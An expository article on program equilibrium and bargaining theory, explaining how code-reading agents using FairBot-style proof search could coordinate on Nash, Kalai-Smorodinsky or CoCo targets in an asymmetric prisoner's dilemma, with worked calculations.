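# Bargaining solutions as shared targets for open-source agents in asymmetric games

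## Why code-reading programs need a target outcome in asymmetric games

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one of the outcomes two parties could reach together, given what each gets if they fail to agree. Economists devised such rules to study how people divide a surplus, but the rules are also relevant when the parties are computer programs. An *open-source agent* is a program that plays a game after reading the source code of the other players' programs. Two open-source agents can secure cooperation in games where players who cannot read each other's code would end up in conflict. But when the players' positions differ, there are usually many ways to cooperate, which favor different sides, and the two programs have to aim for the same one. Four candidates for this shared target are the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value and the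 Random-Order Surplus Extraction (ROSE) value.

### Program equilibrium

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of failed cooperation. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

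In a program game, players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs its player's action. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different one. The setup usually assumes that every program halts (or that failure to halt counts as a default action, such as defection) and that every program has access to its own source code, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) states. Both people and language models can write these programs, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests language models on the task.

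Tennenholtz's example program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both cooperate. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most the payoff of mutual defection, so neither player gains by deviating. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to work by Howard and McAfee in the 1980s and calls the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of its exact copies.

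Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves form a very small clique. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on program games, gives two examples in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. If one programmer leaves an extra space, or writes the same rule as "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate", both programs defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that a stray comment has the same effect. A version in C++ will also defect against a version in Python. A looser check can be exploited. In a tournament held around 2014, as Oesterheld remembers it, many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words, and the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

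### Cooperation by proof and by simulation

A program is more robust if its choice depends on what its opponent does rather than on how the opponent's code is written. The best-known example is FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. The search uses a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express facts about how programs run. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the opponent does too.

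It is much less clear what two FairBots do when they play each other. Each seems to need the other's decision before it can make its own. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and every one of them got it wrong at first. The two programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Under this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this sentence has a proof, then it is true" about a particular sentence, it can also prove the sentence itself.

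Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two FairBots written by different people. Let A be the sentence "the first program cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second program cooperates with the first".

1. If A has a proof, the second program will find it and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true. Both facts follow from reading the code.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, A and B are both true.
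3. A proof of the joint sentence "A and B" contains a proof of each half.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give: if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true. This whole chain is elementary enough to write out inside Peano arithmetic.
5. Step 4 is exactly the condition in Löb's theorem. "A and B" therefore has a proof, both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The argument doesn't depend on the text of the programs, so they can be written in different languages and even, within limits, use different formal systems. They can also differ in design. PrudentBot, another program from the same paper, cooperates with FairBot even though it also requires a proof that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector. This extra requirement lets PrudentBot take advantage of programs that cooperate with everybody.

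A real program cannot search forever for a proof. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two FairBots cooperate once the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists how high the limit must be as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) verifies Critch's theorem, including the length limits, in the proof assistant Lean.

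Löb's theorem applies in the same way whether the outcome is good or bad. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that sounds friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two copies with a large enough search limit defect against each other. The reasoning is the same as above, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", and Duclaux and colleagues make the symmetry exact by proving that swapping the two actions throughout both programs swaps them in the outcome. A pair of proof-searching programs can therefore reach whatever joint outcome their programmers told them to look for, so the programmers have to choose that outcome well.

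Simulation is the other robust method. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulation can start another, but there is a small chance of stopping at every step. The simulations therefore eventually end with a program that cooperates, and every program above it copies that. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prefer this approach for opponents such as large neural networks, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful.

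### The folk theorem

Program equilibria can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A player's *guaranteed payoff*, or minimax value, is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. Tennenholtz proved that a combination of payoffs arises in some program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives every player at least their guaranteed payoff. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, after an older result about repeated games.

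To prove this, take any outcome that meets the condition. Every player submits the same program, which contains each player's part in that outcome and, for each possible deviator, the strategy that holds the deviator down to the guaranteed payoff. If all the submitted programs match, each plays its part. If one differs, the others punish the player who submitted it, who then gets no more than the original outcome would have given.

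Tennenholtz uses "feasible" only for payoffs that players can reach by randomizing independently, which can exclude payoffs that are better for both. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give an example in which two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if both relinquish, neither gets anything. If a shared coin flip decides who fights, each expects 5, but if they randomize separately, the most they can expect on equal terms is 3.125 each. Kalai and colleagues extend the folk theorem to shared lotteries for all two-player games. Bargaining theory also uses this wider notion, in which the *feasible set* is all pairs of expected payoffs the players can reach together, including through joint randomization.

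The equilibria in these proofs still depend on matching text. Cooper and colleagues show that simulation-based programs can achieve nearly the same range of equilibria when they have access to shared random numbers. Without shared random numbers, these programs cannot achieve some of the equilibria.

But the theorem gives almost no guidance on what two programs should do. It permits every efficient agreement that gives each player at least their guaranteed payoff, and many inefficient ones, including mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

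### The Alice and Bob game

The difficulty appears in an invented prisoner's dilemma where the players stand to gain different amounts. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 6, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **Alice defects** | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alice gets 1 more by defecting whatever Bob does (7 instead of 6 if he cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if he defects). Bob gets 2 more by defecting if Alice cooperates and 1 more if she defects. Mutual defection, with payoffs (1,1), is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. These are also the players' guaranteed payoffs, because a player who defects never gets less than 1, and the other player can prevent them from getting more by defecting too.

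The feasible set is a four-sided region with the table's outcomes at its corners. Its upper edge is the *Pareto frontier*, the feasible outcomes from which neither player can gain without the other losing. The frontier runs in a straight line from (0,4) to (6,2), with Bob giving up 1 for every 3 that Alice gains, and then in another from (6,2) to (7,0), with Bob giving up 2 for every 1 that she gains. Neither player will accept less than the guaranteed 1, so the part of the frontier that the folk theorem allows runs from (1, 3⅔) through (6,2) to (6½, 1).

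In this game the players can reach the frontier without a shared coin. On the first line, Alice always cooperates and Bob cooperates with probability q, so Alice gets 6q and Bob gets 4 − 2q. On the second, Bob always cooperates and Alice cooperates with probability p, so Alice gets 7 − p and Bob gets 2p. Even Tennenholtz's narrower theorem therefore shows that every point on the stretch is the outcome of some program equilibrium.

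In a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs for both players, this abundance rarely causes trouble, because mutual cooperation treats the players alike. That makes it a focal point, an outcome that players expect each other to choose because it stands out. But "cooperate if they cooperate" is ambiguous in the Alice and Bob game. Two FairBots would still reach (6,2), where Alice gains 5 over mutual defection and Bob gains 1. Bob might reasonably want something else, so suppose he submits a program that cooperates with probability ¾ if it can prove that Alice's program cooperates, and defects otherwise. If Alice's program cooperated, the outcome would be (4½, 2½), which is much better for both than (1,1). But Alice has submitted FairBot, which looks for a proof that Bob's program cooperates outright. No such proof exists, so FairBot defects. Bob's program then can't prove that Alice's program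 cooperates, so it defects too, and the outcome is (1,1).

Theorists have not settled how a program should treat this sort of partial cooperation. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld asks how much a program should punish an opponent that defects 5% more than expected, and says that the papers on robust program equilibria do not formalize such questions.

### From provable cooperation to bargaining

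Alex Mennen's *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends FairBot's method to games that have no action called "cooperate". It builds on the *modal agent* of Barasz and colleagues, a program whose action depends only on what is provable about its opponent's behavior toward it and toward certain simpler programs. Mennen gives each agent one logical formula per available action, built so that exactly one of them holds, and the agent takes the corresponding action.

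In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. If agents of this kind never randomize, the program version of the game has no equilibrium, because for any finite collection of agents there is another agent that beats them all. Mennen lets an agent choose among finitely many randomized strategies, based on what it can prove about the probabilities with which the others act, and this ensures that an equilibrium always exists.

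Mennen also shows how to improve on an equilibrium when another combination of strategies is better for at least one player and worse for none. Each program plays its part of the better combination if it can prove that all the others play theirs, and otherwise does what it did in the original equilibrium. By Löb's theorem, the programs find these proofs and play the better combination. A player who deviates gains nothing, because the others go back to their original equilibrium strategies.

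In some games, the players could do even better than in this result by randomizing over *which* program to submit. One example is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma where the payoff from exploiting the other side is so high that both players would rather toss a coin to decide who exploits whom. Mennen leaves open whether every game has a fully efficient equilibrium of this kind. This limitation does not affect Alice and Bob, who can reach their whole frontier with programs that randomize only over actions.

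The construction starts from a better combination, and the proof works equally well whichever one is used. Alice and Bob have infinitely many to choose from, and both programs must contain the same one.

This turns the game into a pure bargaining problem. Trust is no longer the obstacle, because a program can offer a deal without risk if it keeps its side only on proof that the other program keeps its own, and otherwise plays the Nash equilibrium. When the game has only one Nash equilibrium, as here, the two players only have to agree on a point on the frontier, with that equilibrium as the known fallback.

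DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) observe in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that work on program games has concentrated on equilibria and neglected what happens when players fail to reach one. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. Suppose each side thinks the other has probably submitted a program that gives way to an inflexible demand. Then each side's best choice, given its beliefs, is to submit "always my slot", and nobody meets. The programs can read each other's code, but this doesn't help because each side committed to its demand when it submitted its program.

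### What a program would do with a bargaining solution

A bargaining solution is a function f that takes a feasible set F and a *disagreement point* d (the payoffs the players get if they fail to agree) and returns a single outcome f(F, d). Alice's program could use one as follows.

1. Compute F and d from the payoff table, then the *target outcome* t = f(F, d), and then the strategies that produce t, one for Alice and one for Bob.
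2. Search, up to a fixed length, for a proof that Bob's program plays Bob's strategy against this program.
3. If the search succeeds, play Alice's strategy.
4. If it fails, play the fallback, which in this game is to defect.

If Bob's program does the same with the same f, the five-step argument for FairBot still holds with "plays its part of t" in place of "cooperates", so the two programs reach t. Neither author gains by switching to another program, provided t gives each at least 1. The programs must use the same payoffs, d and f, but they can differ in language, length and style.

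If Bob's program uses a different rule that picks a different point, both searches fail and both players get 1. A program could reduce this risk by trying several acceptable targets in turn, at successively stronger levels of proof, but the simple version tries only one. The function also has to return exactly one outcome, because a proof search can't use a target as vague as "any reasonable split".

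Tennenholtz's programs fall back on the harshest punishment available when the other player deviates, while Mennen's fall back on a Nash equilibrium. For Alice and Bob, both fallbacks are to defect, so d is (1,1) either way. In games where the fallbacks differ, programmers who agree on f can still disagree about d, which can change the target.

### The scale and zero of utility

The numbers in the payoff table cannot be used to compare utilities between players. A player's utilities represent preferences, including preferences among lotteries, and those preferences determine the numbers only up to a choice of scale and zero point. Multiplying all of Bob's payoffs by 10, or adding 2 to each, does not change how Bob ranks lotteries, so an observer could not tell from Bob's choices which version is correct. The Nash equilibrium and the combinations of actions that make up the frontier also stay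 the same.

Some natural rules for picking a target select a different outcome when one player's payoffs are multiplied by a constant. For example, maximizing the sum of the payoffs selects mutual cooperation in the original table, with a total of 8. If Bob's payoffs are multiplied by 10, the same rule selects the outcome where Alice cooperates and Bob defects, now worth 0 to Alice and 40 to Bob. Alice would do better to refuse any deal and defect.

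The rule "give both players equal payoffs" also depends on where the zero point of each player's payoffs is set. In the original table it selects (3,3), where Alice always cooperates and Bob cooperates half the time. If 2 is added to each of Bob's payoffs, the rule has Bob cooperate three quarters of the time, which gives him only 2½ on the original scale. Measuring each player's gain from the disagreement point fixes this, because a shift in the zero point moves the payoff and the disagreement point together, but the result still depends on scale. "Equal gains" also selects (3,3) in the original table, but if Bob's payoffs are rewritten in units a tenth the size, so that every number is multiplied by 10, it selects a point that gives Alice about 6.24 and Bob about 1.52 in his old units, roughly half of what he got before.

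Two programmers working separately could easily write Bob's preferences in different units. Their programs would then compute different targets from the same rule and the same preferences, and end up at (1,1). To avoid this, the programs need either a rule that selects the same outcome when one player's units change, or an exchange rate between Alice's units and Bob's, which cannot be derived from the preferences alone.

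## The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

Changing the units of either player's payoffs doesn't change the outcome that the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects, so two programs can use either rule without an exchange rate between their payoffs. Each solution is the only rule that satisfies a particular set of four conditions, or axioms, and the two sets have three axioms in common.

### The shared axioms

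Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should expect from a chance to bargain, and answered by listing properties that any reasonable agreement should have. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept three of them:

- *Efficiency.* The outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
- *Independence of utility scale.* Changing the scale or zero point of either player's payoffs does not change which outcome the rule selects.
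- *Symmetry.* If the feasible set and the disagreement point stay the same when the players swap places, both players get the same payoff.

Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, calls these axioms "mostly undisputed", but they do not determine the outcome of the Alice and Bob game. Efficiency rules out mutual defection, but symmetry does not apply directly because Alice and Bob are not in the same position. The fourth axiom links their game to a symmetric one.

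### The Nash solution

Nash's fourth axiom is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If a rule selects an outcome from a feasible set, it must still select that outcome after other outcomes are removed, provided the disagreement point stays the same.

The only rule that satisfies all four axioms maximizes the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. If Alice's payoff is a, Bob's is b, and each gets 1 if they disagree, the product is (a − 1)(b − 1).

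1. On the frontier between (0,4) and (6,2), b = 4 − a/3. The product is therefore (a − 1)(3 − a/3), which expands to −a²/3 + 10a/3 − 3.
2. This is largest where its slope, −2a/3 + 10/3, is zero, which gives a = 5.
3. Bob then gets 4 − 5/3 = 2⅓. The gains are 4 and 1⅓, and their product is 5⅓.
4. On the frontier between (6,2) and (7,0), b = 14 − 2a, and the product is (a − 1)(13 − 2a). It equals 5 at (6,2) and falls from there as Alice's payoff rises, so this stretch contains nothing better.

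The Nash solution is (5, 2⅓). The players reach it if Alice always cooperates and Bob cooperates with probability 5/6.

*Bargaining Solutions* (Demuynck, 2026) gives a step-by-step proof that no other rule fits the axioms. Here is the proof applied to Alice and Bob.

1. Measure gains from the disagreement point, in units of 4 for Alice and 1⅓ for Bob. Each player then gains exactly one unit at the Nash solution. The scale axiom permits this change.
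2. In these units, no feasible outcome has total gains above 2. If one did, a lottery that usually gave the Nash solution and occasionally gave this outcome would have a product above 1, but 1 is the maximum.
3. The feasible outcomes that leave neither player worse off than disagreement therefore fit inside a triangle that contains every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less. The triangle is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry require one unit for each player.
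4. Cutting the triangle down to the real feasible set leaves that outcome available, so by independence it is also the solution of the real game.

In the original payoffs, the long side of the triangle runs from (1, 3⅔) through (6,2) to (9,1). In the real game, Alice can't get 9, and she can't get even 7 without leaving Bob worse off than under disagreement. The Nash solution still gives her a gain of 4, half of the 8 she could have gained in the triangle.

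This result depends on symmetry, which Nash interpreted as equal bargaining skill. Without it, the remaining axioms also allow weighted versions of the rule, which raise each player's gain to a power, called the player's weight, before multiplying. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes these weights as the players' bargaining power. With weights of ½ each, Alice and Bob get the ordinary Nash solution. If Alice's weight rises to ⅝ and Bob's falls to ⅜, the target moves to (6,2). Other weights can select any other efficient outcome from which both players gain. Programs that used weights would have to agree on them, which is as hard as agreeing on the outcome.

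### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with *monotonicity*, which requires that if new outcomes become available but both players' ideal payoffs stay the same, neither player ends up with less. A player's *ideal payoff* is the most that player could get from any agreement that leaves the other at least as well off as disagreement would.

The resulting rule selects the efficient outcome at which both players get the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, notes that Howard Raiffa had proposed this rule in 1953 as a guide for arbitrators.

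1. Alice's ideal payoff comes where Bob gets only 1. On the lower part of the frontier, 14 − 2a = 1 gives a = 6½, a gain of 5½.
2. Bob's ideal payoff comes where Alice gets only 1. On the upper part, b = 4 − 1/3 = 3⅔, a gain of 2⅔.
3. If both get a fraction k of these gains, then a = 1 + 5½k and b = 1 + 2⅔k.
4. Putting both into b = 4 − a/3 and multiplying by 6 gives 16k + 11k = 16, so k = 16/27, or about 0.593.
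5. Alice therefore gets 115/27, about 4.26, and Bob gets 209/81, about 2.58. Alice's payoff is below 6, so the point does lie on the upper part of the frontier.

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Alice again always cooperates, and Bob cooperates with probability about 0.71. Each player gets 59% of their largest possible gain, whereas under the Nash solution Alice gets 73% and Bob gets 50%.

The uniqueness proof starts from a set smaller than the feasible set, whereas Nash's starts from a larger one. The smaller set is the four-sided region whose corners are the disagreement point, the outcomes (6½, 1) and (1, 3⅔), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. This region is symmetric when each player's gain is measured as a fraction of their largest possible gain, so efficiency and symmetry select the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from it. The feasible set contains the region and has the same ideal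 payoffs, so by monotonicity neither player can get less in the full game. No other feasible outcome gives both players at least as much as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so it is also the solution of the full game.

Programmers would have to define the ideal payoffs identically. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) defines a player's ideal payoff as their best payoff among all feasible outcomes, including those the other player would refuse. In the Alice and Bob game, this definition gives ideal payoffs of 7 and 4 and moves the target to (4.2, 2.6). The change is tiny, but programs that used different definitions would fail to cooperate.

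Neither solution compares how strongly the two players want something, but both depend on their attitudes to risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the Union. If the Union's utility is 1 − t and the country's is t, the Nash solution sets the tariff at ½, and doubling the Union's utility does not change it. If the country is risk-averse, with utility √t, the Nash solution lowers the tariff to ⅓ and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lowers it to about 0.38.

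### Bargaining chips

Critics of independence object that options can matter even if nobody would take them. Suppose an outside authority caps Alice's expected payoff at 5 and changes nothing else. The outcome (5, 2⅓) is still available, so the Nash solution still selects it. Alice now gets the most she could from any agreement, while Bob still gets half of his largest possible gain. Before the cap, Alice could have argued that she was giving up outcomes worth as much as 6½ to her and asked for a concession in return. The cap removes that argument, but her payoff under the Nash solution stays the same. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, her ideal payoff falls to 5 and the target moves to (3.67, 2.78), where each player gets two thirds of their largest possible gain.

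The two rules can't differ by more than they do in this capped game. Steinerberger rescales each player's gains to run from 0 to 1 and proves that the two solutions are never more than about 0.37 apart. The example that reaches this limit has the same shape as the capped game, with the players' roles reversed. In the original Alice and Bob game, the distance is about 0.16. Steinerberger considers the rules remarkably close, which may reassure an arbitrator but doesn't help a program that needs an exact match.

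Nash defends independence by arguing that two people who would settle on an outcome from a large set should also be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the outcomes they would not choose. They would then face the smaller set and should make the same choice. This argument is convincing if the players already know what they would choose from the large set, but less convincing if they have only ever faced the small one.

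Another reply is that the bargaining chips were never worth much. Kıbrıs observes that an agreement needs both players, but either can cause disagreement alone. Alice can't impose (6½, 1) on Bob, who would gain nothing from accepting it, so she loses little by giving it up.

Kıbrıs calls the axiom "contraction independence" because theorists still disagree about whether the deleted options are irrelevant. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) modifies the axiom and derives rules that may return more outcomes than the Nash solution does. An open-source agent would need a further rule to choose among the outcomes.

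For programs, the best argument for independence is that it protects the target against arbitrary choices in how someone describes the game. Suppose Bob has a third action, a more generous kind of cooperation that yields (9,1) if Alice cooperates and (7,0) if she defects. Whatever Alice does, Bob does better by defecting than by taking this action, so one programmer might list it and another might leave it out. Including it makes the frontier a single straight line from (0,4) to (9,1).

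The Nash solution is (5, 2⅓) either way. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from (4.26, 2.58) to (5, 2⅓), because Alice's ideal payoff rises to 9. Two programs that both used Kalai-Smorodinsky but started from different tables would aim for different solutions and get 1 each. As long as the disagreement point stays the same, adding any outcome where Alice's payoff plus three times Bob's is at most 12 doesn't change the Nash target, and neither does deleting any outcome the players don't need to reach it.

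### Losing from better options

Monotonicity addresses a different problem with the Nash solution, which is that a player can lose when the available options improve. Suppose mutual cooperation is impossible, and the frontier runs from (1, 3⅔) to (4, 2⅔) and then to (6½, 1). The Nash solution is the corner at (4, 2⅔). Making mutual cooperation possible restores the original frontier, where Bob can get at least as much as before for any given payoff to Alice. If she gets 5, for example, his best payoff rises from 2 to 2⅓. Neither player's ideal payoff changes. But the Nash solution moves to (5, 2⅓), so Bob loses ⅓. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from (4.18, 2.54) to (4.26, 2.58), so both players gain.

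Besides raising a fairness concern, using the Nash solution would give Bob an incentive to make mutual cooperation impossible before the bargaining starts, or to hide that it is possible. Monotonicity removes this incentive as long as the ideal payoffs stay fixed.

Defenders of the Nash solution can reply that the new outcomes change how much Alice gains from Bob's concessions. Beyond (4, 2⅔), each unit Bob gave up used to bring Alice 1½, and now it brings her 3 until they reach mutual cooperation. Moving from (4, 2⅔) to (5, 2⅓) raises her gain over disagreement by a third and lowers his by a fifth. Because the Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains, it keeps shifting payoff toward one player as long as that player's gain rises by a larger percentage than the other's falls.

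The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not protect a player against every such loss either. After Bob's generous action was added to the table, his best payoff for each possible payoff to Alice stayed the same or rose, yet his share fell from 2.58 to 2.33. The axiom allows this because Alice's ideal payoff changed. Giving both players the largest possible equal gain would prevent such losses, but the result would depend on the units used to measure each player's utility.

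For open-source agents, independence seems more valuable than monotonicity. Bob loses only a third of a unit from the violation of monotonicity in the example, but if two programs have different targets because of an extra row or column, both lose everything they could have gained from cooperating.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, rejects both rules on other grounds. If an arbitrator has to give an indivisible item to one of two people, both rules select a coin toss. An arbitrator who maximized expected utility would never strictly prefer the toss to both of its possible results, because the value of the toss is the average of theirs. Peitler instead proposes maximizing the sum of the players' gains, each as a fraction of that player's largest possible gain. In the Alice and Bob game, this selects mutual cooperation, where the fractions are 0.91 and 0.375.

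The objection is weaker here because two programs with different goals need not act like a single arbitrator with consistent preferences. Peitler's rule can also produce a tie, as it does between the two ways of allocating the indivisible item.

### Three or more players

The Nash solution extends easily to larger groups, by multiplying everyone's gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is harder to extend, because Roth proved that with three or more players, no rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity together.

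Roth's example has three players, here called Alice, Bob and Carol. They can agree on an outcome that gives Alice and Carol 1 each and Bob nothing, one that gives Bob and Carol 1 each and Alice nothing, or a lottery between the two. Without an agreement, all three get 0. Each player's ideal payoff is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires equal gains. But Carol's expected gain always equals Alice's and Bob's combined, so the three gains can be equal only if they are all zero. The solution therefore selects the disagreement point, although a coin toss between the two outcomes would give Alice and Bob an expected ½ each and Carol 1.

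The proof compares this game with a larger, symmetric one, where the players can reach any payoffs between 0 and 1 that add up to no more than 2. An efficient and symmetric solution must give each player ⅔ in the larger game. In the smaller game, every efficient outcome gives Carol 1. Moving to the larger game therefore lowers Carol's payoff from 1 to ⅔, which violates monotonicity because the move only adds options and leaves the ideal payoffs unchanged.

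Imai's *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983) repaired the rule by requiring monotonicity only between comparable problems. Imai's version first maximizes the smallest fractional gain, then the next smallest, and so on. In Roth's example, it selects the coin toss.

Treutlein raises another problem, for cases where players share a goal. Suppose two players have the same utility function, a third has a different one, and they have one unit of extra utility to divide between the two goals. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half to the shared goal, as if only one player held it, while the Nash solution gives it two thirds. Treutlein thinks the equal division is wrong, but a rule that gives a goal more when more players hold it also creates an incentive to add players with that goal.

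### The missing disagreement point

Both rules need a disagreement point, which an ordinary payoff table does not specify. Nash avoided this problem by considering only situations where neither person can affect the other without their consent, so "no cooperation" is a definite outcome. Alice and Bob are not in that position, because Alice can reduce Bob's payoff from 2 to 0 by defecting while he cooperates. The point (1,1) still seemed a natural choice because it is both the only Nash equilibrium and the pair of payoffs each player can guarantee.

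Other games have no such obvious candidate. Treutlein defines a bargaining game as an ordinary game with a disagreement point added separately. This point might be the result of all players pursuing their own interests, or a point they have chosen as a threat. The choice can matter a lot, as the following invented game shows. Alice and Bob each yield or insist, and Alice's payoff again comes first.

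| | Bob yields | Bob insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice yields** | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| **Alice insists** | 6, 2 | 0, 1 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In one, only Alice insists, and in another, only Bob does. In the third, Alice insists with probability 50% and Bob with probability 40%, which gives expected payoffs of (3.6, 3). The frontier is a straight line from (3,5) to (6,2), along which the payoffs add up to 8.

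| Disagreement point | Payoffs | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist | 0, 1 | 3.5, 4.5 | 4.2, 3.8 |
| Guaranteed payoffs | 3, 2 | 4.5, 3.5 | 4.5, 3.5 |
| Randomized equilibrium | 3.6, 3 | 4.3, 3.7 | 4.3, 3.7 |
| Only Alice insists | 6, 2 | nothing left to gain | nothing left to gain |
| Only Bob insists | 3, 5 | nothing left to gain | nothing left to gain |

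Two programs could both use the Nash solution and still have targets one unit apart, because they use different disagreement points. In two of these rows, the disagreement point affects the target but the choice of rule does not. No candidate for the disagreement point is clearly right. The equilibria in which only one player insists are already efficient, so using one of them would leave the other player nothing to gain by bargaining. The guaranteed payoffs, 3 for Alice and 2 for Bob, look neutral, but each is the most a player can get when the other insists. If both insist, they get (0,1).

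When two open-source agents fail to agree, their programs' fallbacks together determine the payoffs. Each program's author can therefore move the disagreement point by writing a different fallback, including one chosen as a threat. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) introduced the choice of threats into bargaining theory.

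## The cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value

The *cooperative-competitive value*, or CoCo value, is a formula based on Nash's idea of chosen threats. It takes a payoff table and returns one pair of payoffs, so the programs don't need a separate disagreement point. However, it assumes *transferable utility*, meaning that the players can pay each other in something, such as money, that each of them values linearly. All payoffs then share one unit, and the players can divide a total however they like.

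In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) cite folk theorems, including Tennenholtz's theorem on program equilibrium, as evidence that games with commitments have too many equilibria. They conclude that game theory should recommend one as a focal point. This motive also applies to open-source agents. Kalai and Kalai write mostly about an arbitrator who imposes the value, but add that players who understand the formula can apply it themselves.

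### The formula

Two kinds of game have an obvious answer. If the players always get identical payoffs, they should choose the outcome that is best for both. If the game is zero-sum, so that one player's gain is always the other's loss, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives it a value. One player can guarantee getting at least this value, and the other can prevent them from getting more.

Kalai and Kalai split every two-player game into one game of each kind. The common-interest part gives both players the average of their two payoffs. The zero-sum part gives each player whatever is left over, which is half the difference between them. For Alice and Bob, with one unit of each player's utility worth one unit of money (an exchange rate r of 1, and other rates give other results), the split looks like this:

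| | Original payoffs | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 2 | 4, 4 | 2, −2 |
| Only Alice cooperates | 0, 4 | 2, 2 | −2, 2 |
| Only Bob cooperates | 7, 0 | 3½, 3½ | 3½, −3½ |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The CoCo value is the best outcome of the common-interest part plus the minimax value of the zero-sum part. If A and B are the players' payoff tables, it gives:

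- Alice: ½ max(A + B) + ½ val(A − B)
- Bob: ½ max(A + B) − ½ val(A − B)

Here "max" is the largest entry in the table, and "val" is the value of the zero-sum game in which Alice tries to maximize A − B and Bob tries to minimize it.

1. The largest total is 8, from mutual cooperation, so each player starts with 4.
2. Defecting gives Alice a larger difference whatever Bob does (7 instead of 4, or 0 instead of −4). It gives Bob a smaller one whatever Alice does. Both therefore defect in the zero-sum game, which is worth 0.
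3. The CoCo value is (4,4). The players cooperate, which yields (6,2), and Alice pays Bob 2.

Alice and Bob can't reach (4,4) through their actions alone, because the frontier gives Bob at most 2⅔ when Alice gets 4. Their programs therefore have to include the payment in the deal. Alice's program cooperates and pays 2 if it finds a proof that Bob's cooperates. Bob's program cooperates if it finds a proof that Alice's does both. The argument from Löb's theorem works as before.

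Kalai and Kalai show that the time needed to compute the value grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table, which matters for programs that must finish within a time limit.

### Variable threats

In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) explain how the formula follows from Nash's theory of threats. They credit its simple form to 1984 work by Lloyd Shapley and say that Kalai and Kalai discovered it independently.

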